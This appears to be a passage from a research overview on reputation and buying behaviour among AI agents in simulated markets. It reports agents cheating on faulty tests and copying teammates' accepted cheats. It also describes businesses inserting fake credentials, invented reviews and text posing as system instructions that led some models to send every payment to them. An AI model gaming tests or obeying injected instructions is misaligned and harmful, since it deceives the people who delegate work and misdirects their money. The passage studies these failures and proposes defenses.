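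When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat also raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This difference between developers may not hold in general, because in another 2026 experiment, cited by Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

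Catching cheats only partly deterred other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw one of these submissions went on to cheat. Noting in the record that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82% copied one marked as accepted.

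Reputation systems face a conflict between openness and safety. Checked outcomes are more convincing when anyone can see the work and repeat the test, but this would also let rival agents study a cheat that passed. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. A registry could also publish the result of a check without the work, although delegators would then have to trust whoever ran the check.

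Vaid's agents had an unusually strong incentive to cheat, because honest code could never pass, and the researchers planted the first cheat in most experiments. The effect was also weaker outside the original conversation. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An agent that starts every job with an empty context may therefore be less likely to continue cheating from one client to the next.

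### How LLM buyers choose

A reliable reputation score is of little use if the buyer can be persuaded to ignore it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which LLM agents shopped for restaurant meals and building services on behalf of customers. The buying agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of their offers.

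Buyers chose the first of three offers to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Position in the search results mattered much less for the stronger models, which chose almost evenly among three identical businesses.

A bias toward the first offer does no harm when all the offers are equally good, but it can when a better one arrives later. Bansal and colleagues suspect that it contributed to a drop in the total benefit to customers when they showed buyers 100 search results instead of three. The benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Where buyers have this bias, a business might gain more from replying quickly than from doing better work.

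The researchers also let businesses put false claims in their descriptions. Some invented credentials, such as a mention in the Michelin Guide, or claimed 50,000 satisfied customers. Others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or included text that posed as a system instruction to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although a forceful fake instruction sometimes worked on Gemini. False credentials and invented reviews won extra payments from the small open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Fake instructions often led these two models and GPT-4o to send every payment to the business that used them.

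Yang and colleagues found that more ordinary exaggeration also works. They showed LLM buyers two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. Gemma chose the false listing 80% of the time when it contained a single invented feature, and more often when there were several. The other three models chose it at least 95% of the time. The buyers saw no ratings and could not check the claims, so the listing with more features looked like better value, and choosing it was not necessarily careless.

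The GPT-4o buyers in Lei and colleagues' market saw ratings but still bought everything on sale. This was reasonable given their large budgets. About 17% of the products advertised as high-quality were fakes. A genuine one gained the buyer $4 and a fake lost $4, so an average purchase gained about $2.60. Buyers had reason to avoid a seller only if more than half of its high-quality claims were false. A delegator that can hire only one agent for a job has much more reason to compare scores.

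None of these three experiments tests the choice that the bookkeeping agent faces, between agent B's checked record and a more persuasive card from a rival. Magentic Marketplace kept no record of past results, so buyers never had to weigh its invented reviews against real ones. The closest evidence is Sarker and colleagues' finding that Gemini agents often ignored or set aside informative trust scores when they voted. It is unknown how often a current model would do this when hiring.

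A delegator can reduce the risk by using ordinary code for part of the choice. The code could wait until a deadline, discard every agent whose score is too low, and shuffle the remaining offers before the language model reads them. A persuasive card could then influence only the choice among agents that passed this filter. The code would also have to take scores directly from the reputation system, because an agent's owner can put any score on its card.
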